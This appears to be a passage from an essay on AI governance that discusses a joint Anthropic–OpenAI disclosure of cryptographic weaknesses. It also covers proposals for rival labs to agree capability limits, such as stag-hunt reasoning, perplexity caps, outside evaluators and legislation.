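The best recent test involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.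 Both companies now plan to adopt those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027.

The government had already begun to act. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to switch sooner, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models.

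Withholding a discovery therefore gave some defenders a head start on repairs. But two companies had made such discoveries independently, so a third could too, especially now that everyone knows there is something to find. Outsiders can't tell how long the secret will last.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because neither company was giving up a product by keeping quiet about a way to break encryption, and replacement standards already existed. The inventor of a new paradigm would have a lot to sell and might have no replacement to recommend. It could still follow the same order, first telling a government while the discovery was secret, then warning the public about the danger without explaining the method.

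### Agreeing limits with rivals

None of the options so far would stop rivals from continuing. Carlsmith argues that getting them to stop may be easier than people assume, because the race isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The table gives the risk of human extinction.

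| | The other country rushes | The other country goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 50% if you finish first, 60% if they do | 50% |
| You go slowly | 60% | 10% |

If the other country rushes, you lower the risk a little by rushing too, and you may get to shape the world afterwards. If it goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which few governments would accept in order to win. Each country therefore does best by matching the other, so a country that expects its rival to rush can end up rushing first and causing the rival to follow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

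Carlsmith made up these numbers to illustrate the logic, and he recognises that it can fail. A government or company that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless. Even two that do believe in it need a way to see what the other is doing. Inspectors can monitor the chips and data centres behind today's AI, but they would have no such way to monitor a new paradigm that ran on a few graphics cards.

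Companies have moved towards shared limits, at least in words. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis backed him more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Altman had already talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

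On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would move over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since a limit that moves only when safeguards are ready could still hold a company back. But the proposal names no outside body to decide whether they are ready.

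OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the company's figures as losses, which are the logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7), and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76 (roughly 2.1).

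Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared. He also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity would therefore have missed the shift to reasoning models, the last big change in method. It might not apply at all to LeCun's world models, which don't have to predict text.

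Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary steps. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Governments could also block a dangerous model before release or during training. Lifland supports all of this but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a threshold. Karpf objects to the voluntary version. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf replies that banks obey regulators because the government can punish them.

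Rules like these could bind an inventor's domestic rivals. Carlsmith thinks national regulation has better prospects than international restraint, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. No authority can enforce rules between countries the way a government can at home. He also worries that creating one would concentrate too much power, or that cautious countries would lose ground to authoritarian ones. The United States and China have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomes. A law or treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than most inventors' leads have lasted, so it would help mainly if governments had it in place before the invention.

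Rivals could instead join forces. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this would apply. Companies now trail one another by months, so several could meet that condition at once, and each could claim that the others should help it. A secretive inventor would have to reveal its breakthrough before anyone could offer help. In its November proposal, OpenAI doesn't ask competitors to merge, and it says competition helps prevent a concentration of power.
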